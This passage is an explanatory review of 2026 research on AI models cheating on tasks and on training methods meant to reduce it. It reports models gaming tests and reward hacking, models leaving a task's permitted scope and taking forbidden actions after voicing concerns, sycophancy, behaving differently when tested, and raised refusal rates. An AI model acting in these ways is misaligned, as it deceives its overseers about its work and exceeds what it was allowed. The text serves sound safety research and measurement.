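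Cheating rates across 25 scenarios varied widely between models, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, so a model can be highly capable without cheating often. But we can't conclude from the comparison that capability reduces cheating, because the companies also train their models differently.

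Even a low rate of cheating can matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan recommends aiming for very close to 0%, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that meets 100 such opportunities, with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each, has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

The rates also depend on the test. On CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 11%, the lowest among the models listed in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Muse Spark 1.3 is next at 39%, and Grok is at 78%. Claude does well and Grok badly on both tests, so the broad differences are probably real, but a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which scenarios were tested.

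*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a 2026 paper, found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The paper argues that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is within reach. When it isn't, honesty conflicts with getting the reward, which may be possible only by cheating. Closing simple loopholes in the test environment cut the cheating rate by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without reducing the models' success at the tasks. This is an easy remedy for loopholes that developers can anticipate.

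Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as leaving the permitted scope of a task or doing something the rules forbid. No prompt told the models to cheat, but every frontier model tried to at some point, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. The institute warns that even if the rate of cheating stays constant, the consequences could grow with capability, because more capable models may find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect.

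### Training for consistency

Consistency training rewards a model for giving consistent answers. In one version, the model writes several answers to a question, a rule selects the one to which the model assigns the most confidence, and the developers train the model on that answer. This saves money because nobody has to supply correct answers, but it also means that the objective contains no information about what the developers want.

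Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on models they had first trained to misbehave in particular ways. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the methods that train on a model's own answers reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion parameters, all ten runs increased it, by an average of 23 percentage points.

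The same methods had the opposite effect on emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice. At 70 billion parameters, all ten runs reduced it, by an average of 22 points, so that reversal doesn't necessarily mean that scale makes consistency training dangerous. Africa and Mani call the large-model results exploratory because they ran each condition only once.

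The researchers suspect that consistency training strengthens whatever a model already does reliably and weakens what it does erratically. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, is a stable habit, and only a quarter of all runs reduced it. Larger models may also hack rewards in a more organised way, which would make the hacking harder to remove. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments didn't test it directly at the larger size. Either way, the results are good evidence that making a model more consistent can move it closer to or further from its designers' goals.

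### Rewarding good behaviour

Reinforcement learning can also improve alignment if it rewards the right thing. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI wrote realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computation but only the usual data.

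The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and benefit, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly worse on three. Its scores in science, mathematics and programming didn't fall.

In another experiment, all the new conversations were about health, but the model also improved in unrelated areas. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6% to 40%, which is a large improvement, though the model still cheated often.

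In the most informative comparison, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models on the same conversations but with different rewards. The model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations, while the one rewarded for general helpfulness didn't improve significantly on any. The difference therefore came from the reward. This is strong evidence against the argument that optimisation strength and alignment are the same thing, because extra training on suitable material did not improve alignment until the written objective was closer to the intended one.

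Some of the gains may reflect caution. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusal rate in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But it still scored better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered. A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. However, the model did better on 14 of 16 evaluations that used data from real conversations, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

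The reward for beneficial traits is a proxy, since it depends on written criteria for a good answer. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that optimising such a proxy hard enough could make the model worse by the standard its designers care about. Jagadeesh and colleagues used the new conversations for only 5% of the training data, so their experiments don't show how much more of this training developers could safely do.
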